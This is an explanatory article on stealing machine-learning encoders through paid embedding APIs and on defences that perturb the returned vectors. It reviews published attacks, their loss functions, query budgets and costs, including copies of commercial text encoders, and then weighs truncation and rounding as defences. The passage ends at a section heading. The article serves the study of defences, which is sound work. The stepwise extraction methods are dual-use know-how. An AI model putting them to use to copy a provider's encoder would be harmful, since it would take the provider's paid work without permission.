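# Perturbing embeddings to prevent encoder theft: top-k truncation, feature rounding and feature poisoning

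## How encoders are sold through an API and how they are copied

An encoder is a machine-learning model that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a fixed-length list of numbers. This list is called a feature vector, or an embedding, and each number in it is a feature. Companies such as OpenAI, Cohere and Clarifai sell access to encoders through an embedding API. A customer sends an input, pays a small fee and receives the feature vector, while the encoder stays on the company's servers. A customer who collects enough vectors can use them to train a copy of the encoder.

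Some defences alter each vector before it leaves the server. The provider hopes the altered vector will still be useful to honest customers but will make a thief's copy of the encoder worse. Researchers have mostly studied three alterations: keeping only the largest features, rounding every feature to a few decimals, and adding a perturbation designed to disrupt the copy's training. Most of their experiments date from 2022 to 2024 and used small image encoders.

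### What the customer buys

A feature vector is useful because inputs with similar content get similar vectors. *A Framework for Deductive Semantic Content Analysis at Scale in Science Education* (2025) gives the example of two phrases with nearby vectors, "teachers design a science experiment" and "students test the hypothesis". The vector for "Kittens are cute" is far from both. Image encoders likewise give similar vectors to two photographs of stop signs.

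Many image encoders acquire this ability without human labels, through a method called contrastive learning. The training program makes two altered versions of each picture by cropping, flipping or recolouring it. It then adjusts the encoder so that the two versions get similar vectors and different pictures get dissimilar ones. As a result, the encoder returns nearly the same vector for a picture and its mirror image, which matters for theft.

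An older kind of AI service sells finished answers rather than embeddings. *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* (2025) compares the two using a favourable film review. A sentiment classifier returns a label for the review, while an embedding API returns a vector. The customer has to build something on top of the vector to get an answer.

Suppose a customer wants software that recognises traffic signs and has 39,209 photographs of signs, each labelled as one of 43 types. The customer sends every photograph to the API, stores the vectors it returns, and trains a small model, the downstream classifier, to predict the label from the vector. To classify a new photograph, the customer sends it to the API as well and feeds the resulting vector to the downstream classifier, which predicts the type of sign. The customer therefore pays once for the training photographs and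 again for every prediction.

*StolenEncoder* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2022) applied this workflow to Clarifai's General Embedding encoder, a paid service that then cost $3.20 per 1,000 queries. At that price, querying it with the training photographs and 12,630 test photographs would cost about $166.

Some customers use encoders for search rather than to build a classifier. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) describes search systems that use a text encoder to turn the query and all documents into vectors, then return the documents whose vectors are most similar to the query's.

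### How the thief makes a copy

Liu and colleagues also describe the theft that most later work on these defences starts from. The thief is a paying customer who can only send inputs and read the vectors returned. The thief doesn't know the design, training data or training method of the provider's model (the target encoder), but has a modest set of unlabelled images (the surrogate dataset). The goal is to use as few queries as possible to produce a stolen encoder that supports downstream classifiers as accurate as those built on the target encoder.

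The thief sends each surrogate image to the API once and saves the vector. Training then starts from a stolen encoder with random weights and repeatedly adjusts those weights to make the following loss smaller:

L = (1/|D|) · Σ d(fₜ(x), fₛ(x)) + λ · (1/|D|) · Σ d(fₜ(x), fₛ(A(x)))

Both sums run over the images x in the surrogate dataset D, and |D| is the number of those images. fₜ(x) and fₛ(x) are the vectors that the target encoder and the stolen encoder produce for x. A(x) is a randomly altered version of the image (flipped, recoloured or turned grey), and d is a distance between two vectors. Liu and colleagues used the ordinary straight-line distance for d and set λ, the weight on the second sum, to 20.

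The first sum trains the copy to match the target's vectors on the surrogate images themselves. With only a few thousand images, this is too little training, so the second sum trains the copy to match on altered images too. Strictly, the thief should compare fₛ(A(x)) with fₜ(A(x)), the target's own vector for the altered image, but that would take a new query for every image in every pass over the data. Liu and colleagues avoided these queries by reusing the saved fₜ(x), which works because, as a by-product of contrastive learning, the target encoder gives nearly the same vector for x and A(x).

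They measured success with two accuracies, which nearly all later experiments adopt in some form. Target accuracy (TA) measures how useful the service is to a customer, as the share of test images that a downstream classifier labels correctly using the vectors the API returns. Stolen accuracy (SA) is the same share for a downstream classifier that uses the stolen encoder's vectors. Perturbing the API's vectors affects the customer's classifier both in training and at every prediction, but it affects the thief only while training the copy, because the stolen encoder then produces its own vectors.

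The table compares four ways for the thief to obtain an encoder. The target encoder was trained on CIFAR10, a collection of 50,000 small training photographs, and the thief had 2,500 images from a different collection, ImageNet. The downstream task was classifying traffic signs.

| The thief's method | Queries to the API | SA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Train an encoder on its own images, no theft | 0 | 71.40 |
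| Steal with the first sum only | 2,500 | 51.50 |
| Steal with both sums, new queries for altered images | 252,500 | 79.11 |
| Steal with both sums, reusing saved vectors | 2,500 | 79.17 |

Reusing the vectors cut the number of queries about a hundredfold without reducing accuracy. The second row shows that a crude theft did much worse than no theft, so the vectors are worth buying only if the thief trains well on them.

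The choice of distance also affected SA. In the same setting, straight-line distance gave an SA of 79.43% (the figure in the main results, slightly different from the 79.17% above), and cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two vectors, gave 61.07%.

### How good and how cheap the copies are

Without a defence, the copies came close to the originals. The next table gives Liu and colleagues' results for six target encoders: three they trained themselves, one from Google, OpenAI's CLIP, and one from Clarifai. The house numbers come from street photographs.

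| Target encoder | Images the thief sent | Traffic signs, TA / SA (%) | House numbers, TA / SA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own, from STL10 | 5,250 | 74.97 / 74.57 | 56.97 / 73.50 |
| Own, from Food101 | 4,545 | 79.69 / 78.12 | 62.22 / 77.50 |
| Own, from CIFAR10 | 2,500 | 80.67 / 79.43 | 59.63 / 77.04 |
| Google, from ImageNet | 64,058 | 75.29 / 76.96 | 72.73 / 78.56 |
| OpenAI's CLIP | 113,000 | 80.46 / 74.50 | 70.87 / 71.27 |
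| Clarifai's General Embedding | 5,000 | 61.00 / 58.16 | 67.21 / 68.42 |

On house numbers, the copies of the three small encoders beat their originals by 15 points or more. Liu and colleagues suspect that the thief's ImageNet pictures resemble house numbers more than the targets' own training pictures do. SA can exceed TA even without a defence, so readers need the undefended values of both to interpret a table of defence results in which SA is higher.

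Keeping the training data secret gave little protection. SA was 78.81% when the thief used images from the CIFAR10 encoder's own training set, 78.84% with other images from the same collection, and 79.43% with unrelated images.

Stealing Clarifai's encoder took 5,000 queries, which cost $16, and about six minutes of training on one graphics card. Liu and colleagues paid $931.60 to train and test their four downstream classifiers legitimately through the same API, which was the price of querying it with the 291,128 images in the four datasets. The saving therefore depends on how many vectors a customer needs. A customer who needs fewer than 5,000 in total would save nothing in query fees by stealing the encoder, but one with a large dataset or a steady flow of predictions would save nearly all of those fees.

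Against the cost of building an encoder from nothing the saving can be far larger. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and captions, with 592 graphics cards running for 432 hours. The copy took 113,000 images and 53.9 hours on one card. (CLIP is public, so nobody needs to steal it; it stood in for a private encoder of the same size.)

Two later attacks improved on this one. *Can't Steal?* (Sha, He and colleagues, 2023) introduced Cont-Steal, which queries the API with newly altered images in every pass. It trains the copy to match the target's vector for the same image and to move away from the vectors of other images. *Refine, Discriminate and Align* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) introduced RDA, which keeps that idea but averages the target's vectors for about ten altered versions of each image into one fixed training goal. RDA therefore needs less than 10% of Cont-Steal's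 queries. With 10% of the queries, RDA's copies were on average 5.20 points more accurate than Cont-Steal's over seven tasks.

Sha and colleagues put the cost of their attack on a small encoder at $11.83, compared with $58.68 to train the same encoder from scratch. Their total seems to include $10 for queries, enough for 10,000 at their assumed price of $1 per thousand. That looks low for an attack that needs new queries in every pass, so the attack may save less money on an encoder this small than they estimated.

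### Why vectors give away more than labels

Thieves copied classifiers through paid APIs for years before they turned to encoders. In *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction*, Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues (2022) tested whether encoders are easier to copy than classifiers. They trained an encoder on CIFAR10 and let a thief copy it from the vectors it returned. Then they added a final layer to the encoder, so that it returned one of ten labels, and let a thief copy it from those labels.

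The original reached 79.0% on CIFAR10, and the copy from vectors reached 75.5%. The copy from labels reached 66.9%, even after Dziedzic and colleagues retrained its last layer for the task. The difference between the copies was often larger on tasks that the ten labels did not cover. For house numbers, the copy from vectors reached 69.6% and the copy from labels 38.1%.

The reason is the amount of information in each answer. One label out of ten carries at most 3.3 bits, while a vector from the same encoder holds 512 numbers, and larger image encoders commonly return 2,048. Two photographs of dogs get the same label, but their vectors can differ in ways that reflect pose, colour or background. A copy trained on labels learns little more than the boundaries between ten classes, which are of little help in reading house numbers.

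Sha and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured agreement, the share of test images on which the copy and the original give the same answer. When the thief queried with the provider's own training images, agreement was 0.785 for copying from vectors and 0.712 for copying from labels. With pictures of house numbers as the surrogate dataset, the figures were 0.507 and 0.192. Vectors help most when the thief's images are a poor match for the target, as they often will be in a real theft.

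### Text, graph and multimodal encoders

Most of the image experiments used research encoders. Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024), in *Can't Hide Behind the API*, copied two live commercial text encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and Cohere's embed-english-v3.0. They bought vectors for roughly nine million web passages and search queries, for about $88 from OpenAI or $68 from Cohere, then trained copies starting from BERT, a public language model. Training each of the larger copies took 268 hours on one rented graphics card and cost about $198, so stealing either encoder cost under $300 in total.

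Tamber and colleagues tested the copies on search, using a score out of 100 that is higher when relevant documents rank near the top. On 17 collections unlike the training text, OpenAI's encoder averaged 52.5 and its copy 46.7, while Cohere's encoder averaged 52.8 and its copy 47.1. On text like the training data, the copy of Cohere's encoder scored slightly higher than the original, 71.8 to 71.1.

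The copies did better when the API had encoded the documents and the copy encoded only the queries. In this setup, the copy of Cohere's encoder scored 51.9 on the unfamiliar collections, less than a point below the original. A thief who has already paid for a large index of vectors can therefore keep searching it without paying for each query. An unrelated free encoder cannot be used this way, because its vectors are not compatible with those in the index.

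Plain cosine distance worked best here, although it had done badly on images. Both companies return vectors of length one, so a loss that ignores length discards no information. Tamber and colleagues also tried the contrastive loss of Sha and colleagues, which scored 47.1 at the better of two settings, against 52.1 for cosine distance.

Cohere's encoder was the easier of the two to copy. Tamber and colleagues argue that this is probably because it too descends from BERT, and they advise providers to hide such facts. That can be hard to do. Raelijohn and colleagues have since shown that an attacker can work out which of several known encoders a search system uses by seeing only which documents it retrieves, without any vectors, scores or ranking.

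Encoders for graphs, which are networks of items and links such as academic papers and their citations, can also be copied. In *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models*, Xu, Qian and colleagues (2025) copied GraphCLIP, which places parts of a graph and pieces of text in one shared space of vectors. Their loss was only the squared distance between the target's vectors and the copy's. They report that a copy took 0.07% of the original's training time and lost 0.0015 in average accuracy. Their table for the full theft shows a slightly wider but still small gap, with the best of three copies averaging 62.0% over seven datasets and the original 62.4%. That copy had 2.9 million adjustable weights, compared with the original's 128 million.

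GraphCLIP classifies a new item by comparing its vector with the vectors of written labels, which a public text encoder produces. A thief who copies the graph encoder can pair it with the same text encoder and get the whole system's abilities. Xu and colleagues argue that the method would work on any encoder with this design, including encoders for images, audio and three-dimensional scans, but they tested it only on graphs.

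Other recent attacks do not use feature vectors. *Medical Multimodal Model Stealing Attacks via Adversarial Domain Alignment* (2025) copies a model that writes reports on medical images by training on its reports. *Steal the Patch Size* (2026) recovers the settings a vision-language model uses to cut up its input images. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes how researchers recovered one layer of OpenAI's production language models for less than $20, using the probabilities that the API attached to words. Altering embeddings does not protect against any of these attacks. Research on stealing image encoders also continues, and *BESA* (2025) targets encoders whose providers already perturb the vectors.

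### When a defence has worked

A low SA is not enough to show that a defence is any good. A provider could return random numbers and ruin every copy, along with the service. The useful quantity is selectivity, meaning how much more a defence lowers SA than TA, in percentage points:

selectivity = (SA before − SA after) − (TA before − TA after)

Suppose a defence takes SA from 79% to 65% and TA from 80% to 74%. The thief loses 14 points and the customer loses 6, so the selectivity is 8. A selectivity of zero means that both lose equally, and a negative value means that the customer loses more. Because the formula compares changes, it still works in cases such as the house numbers, where SA was higher than TA before any defence was applied.

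Selectivity doesn't account for the accuracy a thief could reach without stealing. In the first table above, an encoder that the thief trained on its own 2,500 images, without any queries, reached 71.40%, and theft raised this by only 7.77 points, to 79.17%. A defence that pushes SA below 71.40% makes theft pointless in this setting, because the thief would pay for queries and get a worse encoder than it could train without them.

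An honest customer can also train an encoder on 2,500 images, so they have no reason to pay for vectors that give a TA below 71.40%. A successful defence has to bring SA below that threshold while keeping TA well above it. The threshold also changes with the number of images the thief has. With 1,500 images, training an encoder gave 66.42% and stealing one gave 77.73%.

In 2026, a thief who wants a text encoder is better off downloading a good one for free than training one. Tamber and colleagues cite Arctic-Embed, an openly released encoder that began as the smaller version of BERT. It scored 55.1 on a standard set of search tasks, where OpenAI's encoder scored 55.4 and Cohere's 55.0. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) examines when a commercial API is worth its extra cost and delay. If a free encoder performs as well as the paid one, even a perfect copy gives the thief little beyond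 the ability to search an index that the API has already encoded, so the defences matter most for encoders that no public model can match.

### Defences borrowed from classifiers

Perturbation changes the vectors so that any model a thief trains on them performs worse. Detection involves looking for accounts that behave like thieves. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) frames this as monitoring traffic over time, because each query looks harmless on its own. Watermarking adds a hidden mark that a copy is meant to inherit, so that the owner can later check for it to prove the theft. Dziedzic and colleagues tested one such scheme on image encoders.

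The three perturbations in this literature all began as defences for classifier APIs. A classifier usually returns a confidence score for every possible label, and those scores help a thief much more than the winning label alone. Liu and colleagues trace rounding the scores to work on several attacks, including the classifier theft that Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated in 2016. They trace returning only the k highest scores to work on membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. Orekondy and colleagues then tried this defence against theft. They also developed prediction poisoning, which shifts the scores in the direction that most disrupts a copy's training. Liu and colleagues applied all three defences to feature vectors and judged none of them sufficient.

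Defences that alter a classifier's scores rely on its top label, which an encoder's output lacks. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph scores of 0.71 for a stop sign, 0.22 for a yield sign and 0.07 for a speed limit. The provider can change these scores as long as the same label stays on top, for example by returning 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. A customer who reads only the top label still gets "stop sign", while a thief gets misleading information about the model's confidence.

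A feature vector has no such fixed point, because none of its 512 numbers is the answer and any of them may matter to some customer's task. According to Dziedzic and colleagues, prediction poisoning would therefore require the provider to find a perturbation that harms the training of a copy but not the training of an honest customer's classifier. To compute it, the provider would need stand-ins for the thief's encoder and the customer's classifier, as well as the customer's intended labels, which the API never receives. With many customers, the provider would have to guess many sets of labels, and each additional task would narrow the choice of perturbations that harm none of them.

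## Top-k truncation, or returning only the largest features

With top-k truncation, the API returns only the k largest features of each vector and sets the rest to zero. The provider chooses k. The method needs no stand-in models or training, and it adds almost no computation to each query.

### How the API truncates a vector

With an encoder that produces 512 features, the API handles each query in four steps:

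1. Run the encoder on the input to get all 512 features.
2. Rank the features by size.
3. Leave the k largest as they are, in their original positions, and set the others to zero.
4. Return the result, which is still a list of 512 numbers.

The features have to stay in their original positions because a downstream classifier learns what each position means. The API uses the same k for every query but keeps different features for different inputs. It might keep features 7 and 300 for a stop sign, and features 12 and 41 for a dog. Some text encoders offer a standard option to shorten the vector, which instead keeps the same features for every input.

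Defenders hope that the large features record what a picture mainly shows, which is enough for most customers, while the small ones carry finer detail that a good copy of the encoder has to reproduce. The idea comes from classifier APIs that return only their highest scores. Sha and colleagues say the aim is to reduce how much information about the image the vector contains.

However, it isn't clear in advance that a thief needs the small features any more than a customer does. Small features contribute little to the distance that the thief's training reduces, so removing them makes the training target only slightly wrong.

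### Two meanings of "largest"

Features can be negative, so there are two ways to rank them. Liu et al. rank by absolute value, so −0.6 counts as larger than 0.4. Sha et al. and Wu et al. describe keeping the "first k largest number" of each embedding. Read literally, that means ranking by plain value, which puts −0.6 below 0.02. *BESA* gives the absolute-value rule when it reviews earlier defences, but "the K largest elements" when it describes its own experiments.

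The difference can be large. The table applies both rules to a vector of six features with k = 3.

| Rule | Vector returned | Cosine with the original |
|---|---|---|
| No truncation | (0.9, −0.05, 0.4, 0.02, −0.6, 0.1) | 1 |
| Largest by absolute value | (0.9, 0, 0.4, 0, −0.6, 0) | 0.995 |
| Largest by plain value | (0.9, 0, 0.4, 0, 0, 0.1) | 0.854 |

A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point in exactly the same direction. For a truncated vector, the cosine with the original has a simple form:

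cosine = √(sum of squares of the kept features / sum of squares of all features)

The squares of all six features sum to 1.3429. The squares of the kept features sum to 1.33 under the absolute-value rule but only 0.98 under the plain-value rule, which keeps 0.1 instead of −0.6. Dividing either sum by 1.3429 and taking the square root gives the truncated vector's length relative to the original. Because truncation shortens the vector, a company that returns vectors of length one, as OpenAI and Cohere do, would have to rescale them afterward.

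The formula implies that ranking by absolute value always gives the highest cosine possible with k features. Ranking by signed value can do badly even when k is large. With k = 5, it discards only the −0.6 from this vector, but the cosine is just 0.856. Ranking by absolute value reaches 0.933 with two features.

Work on compressing embeddings has used both rules. *The Future is Sparse* (2025) presents a method for recommender systems that aims to preserve a vector's direction and keeps the entries with the largest absolute values. The method in *Beyond Matryoshka* (2025) sets every negative number to zero before it selects the k largest, so either rule would select the same entries.

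The three teams' different definitions of top-k probably produced the same vectors in the image experiments too. All three tested it on ResNet18, a standard image network with 18 layers. In its usual form, the network's last layers set negative values to zero and average the results, so its 512 features cannot be negative. The definitions are equivalent for these features if the teams took them from that point, as is normal.

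The choice would matter for text encoders, whose features take both signs. In *When Is 0.1% Enough?*, Kisako, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2026) reduced every feature of the text encoder Qwen3-Embedding-8B to a single bit recording whether it was above zero. Performance fell only slightly, so the signs alone contain much of the information customers use. Plain-value truncation would do needless damage to text embeddings because it deletes every negative feature unless k exceeds the number of positive ones.

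### What truncation did to customers and thieves

Liu and colleagues published the most complete results in 2022. They truncated the vectors of the three encoders they had trained themselves, on STL10 and CIFAR10 (everyday objects and animals) and on Food101. The thief trained a larger network, ResNet34, on the truncated vectors. The thief did not adjust for the truncation, although the zeros are easy to spot. The customer trained and tested a classifier on truncated vectors. The downstream task was classifying traffic signs, which Liu and colleagues considered the hardest of their four. The third figure in each cell is the selectivity, in percentage points.

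| k | STL10: TA (%) / SA (%) / selectivity | Food101: TA (%) / SA (%) / selectivity | CIFAR10: TA (%) / SA (%) / selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 (no defence) | 74.97 / 74.57 / 0 | 79.69 / 78.12 / 0 | 80.67 / 79.43 / 0 |
| 200 | 74.97 / 75.10 / −0.5 | 79.32 / 78.27 / −0.5 | 80.62 / 78.86 / 0.5 |
| 100 | 72.85 / 74.87 / −2.4 | 76.35 / 78.29 / −3.5 | 78.07 / 78.66 / −1.8 |
| 50 | 67.93 / 72.68 / −5.2 | 69.35 / 77.14 / −9.4 | 72.57 / 74.48 / −3.2 |
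| 30 | 60.99 / 69.77 / −9.2 | 62.91 / 75.84 / −14.5 | 68.24 / 69.49 / −2.5 |
| 10 | 48.67 / 63.44 / −15.2 | 47.40 / 61.30 / −15.5 | 56.59 / 61.39 / −6.0 |
| 5 | 41.06 / 47.76 / −7.1 | 36.36 / 28.16 / 6.6 | 47.77 / 51.59 / −5.1 |
| 1 | 18.59 / 17.58 / 0.6 | 16.65 / 17.58 / −2.5 | 26.28 / 21.06 / 4.0 |

Keeping 200 of the 512 features changed no accuracy by more than 0.6 points, so neither customers nor thieves needed the other 312 for this task. At k = 100, customers lost 2 to 3 points of accuracy, while no thief lost as much as 1 point.

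The gap then widened as k fell. With the STL10 encoder, the customer lost 7.0 points and the thief 1.9 at k = 50. At k = 10, the customer lost 26.3 points and the thief 11.1, a selectivity of −15.2. At the same k, selectivity was −15.5 for Food101 and −6.0 for CIFAR10.

Selectivity was negative in 17 of the 21 truncated settings. In two of the four exceptions, it was positive but less than 1 point. Another exception was CIFAR10 at k = 1, where selectivity was 4.0 but the customer's accuracy was 26%.

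The remaining exception is Food101 at k = 5, where TA was 36.36% and SA 28.16%. Between k = 10 and k = 5, the thief lost 33 points and the customer lost 11, which brought selectivity to 6.6. Liu and colleagues don't discuss this result, and they conclude that SA is close to or above TA at every k. The other two encoders showed nothing similar, so one bad training run may be the cause. Even if the effect is real, it would be little use to a provider, because the customer's classifier misclassified nearly two thirds of the signs.

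SA was higher than TA in 16 of the 21 settings, so the stolen encoder would often have given customers better accuracy than the paid API. This is possible because the copy produces its own full vectors. With the Food101 encoder at k = 30, a classifier built on the copy was 75.84% accurate, compared with 62.91% for one built on the paid API.

The thief could reach 71.40% on CIFAR10 without any queries, so truncation would make theft pointless only if it pushed SA below that. No tested value of k did this while keeping TA above 71.40%. At k = 50, SA was still 74.48%. At k = 30, SA fell to 69.49%, but TA also fell, to 68.24%.

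One reason theft still works after such heavy truncation may be that the positions of the remaining features are themselves informative. The choice of 10 features out of 512 can carry up to 68 bits of information, compared with at most 3.3 bits for one label out of ten.

### Tests against stronger thieves

Sha and colleagues tested top-k against Cont-Steal and a simpler attack that only matches vectors. The target was a ResNet18 encoder trained on CIFAR10, and they set k to 512, 200, 50, 10 and 1. The customer's task was to classify STL10 photographs, and the thief's surrogate images also came from STL10, which helps the thief. With no defence, TA was 73.4% and Cont-Steal's SA was 72.9%.

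Top-k reduced the success of theft more than any other defence they tried, but it also made the target encoder much less useful. They show the top-k results only as a chart, so the results can't be compared exactly with Liu and colleagues' figures. The ranking of defences also depends on how harshly they applied each one. At k = 1, the API returns only one of 512 features, and almost any attack would do badly with that.

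Wu and colleagues ran a similar test against RDA, using CIFAR10 as both the encoder's training data and the customer's task. This choice favours the provider, because the target encoder performs best on the kind of image it was trained on. Before any defence, the copy reached only 86% of the target's accuracy. Lowering k weakened the theft but still hurt the target severely, and they consider RDA robust to the defence. They also published their results as a chart without exact numbers.

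RDA averages the embeddings of altered versions of each image, which should help it against truncation because a feature just outside the top k in one version may be in the top k in another. The average would then have fewer zeros than any single embedding. The published test doesn't isolate this effect.

The three tests agree although they used different attacks and tasks, which makes the result more convincing. But all three used a small ResNet18 encoder with 512 features, so they are weaker evidence about large commercial encoders, and none of them covers text.

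### Choosing k

A provider has to choose k without knowing what customers will do with the vectors. Suppose one photograph has the six-feature vector used above, and a second has the same vector except that its last feature is −0.1 instead of 0.1. Under the absolute-value rule with k = 3, the API returns (0.9, 0, 0.4, 0, −0.6, 0) for both. This doesn't affect a customer whose labels depend on the large features, but a customer whose labels depend on the last feature can't train any downstream classifier to tell the photographs apart. With k = 4, the API would also return the last feature, which is enough for both customers.

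The number of features a text embedding can lose without much harm varies widely with the task. In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025) kept only the first features of each vector and measured the loss. For gte-Qwen2, an encoder that produces 3,584 features, classification accuracy hardly fell when they kept just 8. Keeping 512 lowered search scores by about 1.5 points, and those scores declined steadily as they removed more. Kisako and colleagues found that the same encoder's search results were already worse at 1,024 features, while classification, clustering and similarity scores stayed nearly flat down to 256.

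Tsukagoshi and Sasano connect these differences to intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many independent numbers are needed to describe how a set of vectors varies. For gte-Qwen2, the estimate was about 22 for classification vectors, 32 to 36 for search and 38 for sentence similarity. The estimates don't fully match the measured losses, because clustering had the lowest estimate, about 11, but tolerated shortening less well than classification did.

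These numbers don't translate directly into a value of k, because both studies removed the same features from every vector. Top-k keeps each vector's largest features, so it should lose less when it keeps the same number of features. The right k also depends on how hard the classification task is, so a provider who tested only easy tasks would set it too low. Most of the text tasks had only two labels, such as positive and negative reviews, and 8 features were enough. When the task was to tell 43 traffic signs apart, keeping the 10 largest features lowered customers' accuracy by 24 to 32 points.

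The safe number of features also depends on the encoder. Cutting gte-Qwen2 to 128 features lowered its clustering score by 0.8 points. The same cut lowered E5-large's score by about 13 points, even though E5-large kept a larger share of its 1,024 features.

Removing the right features can even improve search. In *Learning to Select* (2026), search worked best with roughly 20–40% of the features, and keeping more than half brought little benefit or did slight harm. But a trained model chose the features for each query based on its content. An embedding API can't do this for stored documents, because it encodes them before anyone searches. It can only keep the features that are large in the document, and a later query may depend on a small one.

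Some text encoders, such as gte-Qwen2, take a written instruction that names the task. A provider of such an encoder could set a low k for classification requests and a high k for search. But a thief could request search vectors, so the most demanding task would still determine how many features the thief receives.

A provider can also train the encoder's output for truncation. *Beyond Matryoshka* converts each embedding into a longer vector and trains the conversion so that the k largest entries retain most of the useful information. This should make the truncated embeddings more useful to customers when k is small. It would probably help the thief too, since everyone who pays for a query gets the information in those k entries.

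It is hard to tell what real providers do. *BESA* says many of them have adopted perturbation defences, but its example is an experiment by Liu and colleagues on an encoder they trained themselves, which doesn't show that any company truncates its vectors or what k it would choose.

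## Feature rounding, or returning fewer decimals

With feature rounding, the API returns every feature, but only to a fixed number of decimals, m, whereas top-k truncation deletes most features and returns the rest exactly. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a feature of 0.0123 becomes 0.01 at m = 2. The idea is that a thief who trains on coarser vectors may end up with a worse copy. Like truncation, rounding needs no stand-in encoder and adds almost no computation to a query.

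### The rounding grid

Rounding to m decimals moves each feature to the nearest multiple of q = 10⁻ᵐ. At m = 2, the possible values are …, −0.01, 0, 0.01, 0.02, …, and no feature moves by more than q/2 = 0.005.

If a feature's values spread over many steps, they land at more or less arbitrary places between grid points. The error is then about equally likely to take any value from −q/2 to q/2. Such an error averages zero and has a variance of q²/12, which makes its typical size about 0.29 of a step. Over a vector with d features, the squared errors add up to about d·q²/12. For a vector of length one, that gives a simple estimate of how far rounding turns it:

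cosine with the original ≈ 1 / √(1 + d·q²/12)

*Statistical Theory of Quantization* (Widrow, Kollár and Liu, 1996) sets out when it is safe to treat rounding error as random noise of this kind. For values that follow a bell curve, the rounding step can be as large as their standard deviation. Even then, two values with a correlation of 99% have rounding errors with a correlation of only 1%, so the errors don't push the vector in any particular direction. Most other distributions need a step much smaller than the standard deviation. A sudden jump in the distribution at zero also makes it less safe to treat the error as noise, and the features of ResNet18 may well have such a jump, since they normally cannot be negative.

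The approximation fails badly when the step is much larger than the features. Every feature smaller than half a step becomes zero, so the error is the feature with its sign reversed.

### Why the number of decimals depends on scale

The damage depends on the size of the rounding step relative to the size of the features, so m alone does not determine it. If a provider multiplied every feature by ten, rounding to one decimal would do as much damage as rounding the original features to two.

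This matters for commercial text encoders such as OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, one of the encoders whose embeddings Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tried to turn back into text in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* Its vectors have 1,536 features and a length of one, so the squares of the features sum to one and a typical feature is about 1/√1,536, or 0.026. The table shows what rounding does to four made-up features of about that size, and to the direction of a whole vector whose features follow a bell curve.

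| Decimals returned | Four sample features | Cosine with the original |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.0312, −0.0087, 0.0544, −0.0219 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.031, −0.009, 0.054, −0.022 | 0.9999 |
| 2 | 0.03, −0.01, 0.05, −0.02 | 0.994 |
| 1 | 0, 0, 0.1, 0 | about 0.52 |

Rounding to three decimals leaves the vector almost unchanged, and rounding to two changes its direction only slightly. At one decimal, the rounding step is four times the size of a typical feature, and the noise formula no longer works (it would give 0.66). Only features larger than 0.05 in absolute value, about 5% of them, or 77 out of 1,536, avoid being rounded to zero. Nearly all of these become 0.1 or −0.1.

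At this scale, rounding to one decimal is a crude form of top-k truncation with k near 77. Keeping the same 77 features at full precision would raise the cosine only slightly, to 0.53. Returning only the sign of every feature, which takes one bit each, would preserve direction much better than rounding, with a cosine of about 0.80. This fits the finding by Kisako and colleagues that a text encoder still worked well with one bit per feature.

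Rounding to a given m also distorts embeddings more when they have more features, because the features of a vector of length one must then be smaller on average. After rounding to one decimal, about 112 of the 1,024 features in Mistral's mistral-embed would remain nonzero, compared with only about 17 of the 3,072 in OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large.

Sha et al. and Wu et al. describe the defence as truncating each value to a chosen number of digits. Taken literally, this turns 0.0187 into 0.01, whereas rounding to two decimals gives 0.02. Truncation can move a feature by almost a full step in the last decimal place kept, and its typical error is twice that of rounding. Truncating to one decimal would reduce most text-embedding-3-small vectors to all zeros. Both teams may mean ordinary rounding, but a provider who followed their wording could damage the embeddings far more than intended.

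### What rounding did to customers and thieves

Liu and colleagues tested rounding the same way as top-k truncation, on the same three encoders with traffic signs as the downstream task. The last figure in each cell is again the selectivity.

| m | STL10: TA (%) / SA (%) / selectivity | Food101: TA (%) / SA (%) / selectivity | CIFAR10: TA (%) / SA (%) / selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rounding | 74.97 / 74.57 / 0 | 79.69 / 78.12 / 0 | 80.67 / 79.43 / 0 |
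| 3 | 75.23 / 76.47 / −1.6 | 79.43 / 78.83 / −1.0 | 80.82 / 78.59 / 1.0 |
| 2 | 74.62 / 75.69 / −1.5 | 79.28 / 78.08 / −0.4 | 80.50 / 79.08 / 0.2 |
| 1 | 66.25 / 75.10 / −9.3 | 70.13 / 78.73 / −10.2 | 72.87 / 77.05 / −5.4 |

Rounding to two or three decimals changed TA by less than half a point and SA by less than two points. Rounding to one decimal lowered TA, the customers' accuracy, by 8.7 points with the STL10 encoder, 9.6 with Food101 and 7.8 with CIFAR10. SA rose by 0.5 points with STL10 and 0.6 with Food101, and fell by 2.4 with CIFAR10.

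Liu and colleagues write that both accuracies are "not sensitive to the granularity of the feature values" because they are similar at all three settings. This is a fair description of SA, but TA clearly drops at one decimal. They also describe SA as close to TA at that setting, but it is 4 to 9 points higher.

Differences of about 2 points in the table are probably due to chance in training. With the STL10 encoder, SA rose by 1.9 points at three decimals, more than at either coarser setting, and there is no obvious reason why such slight rounding would help a thief. Chance does not explain the customers' losses at one decimal, which are at least four times as large as these differences and appear with all three encoders.

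Their main conclusion, that rounding doesn't prevent theft, still holds. But the misreading could lead a provider to believe that TA is insensitive to m and return one decimal as a harmless precaution, which would lower accuracy for customers and barely hinder thieves.

The losses also resemble those from truncation. For every encoder, rounding to one decimal left TA within 1.7 points of its value with only the 50 largest features, while SA was 1.6 to 2.6 points higher. This may be because many of these encoders' features were below 0.05, so rounding set them to zero. If so, rounding would harm customers in much the same way as top-k.

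Theft was also still worthwhile after rounding. With vectors from the CIFAR10 encoder rounded to one decimal, the thief's copy reached 77.05%, compared with 71.40% for an encoder trained without any queries. The paying customer got 72.87%, only 1.47 points more than the encoder trained without queries.

### Two tests that found little effect on either side

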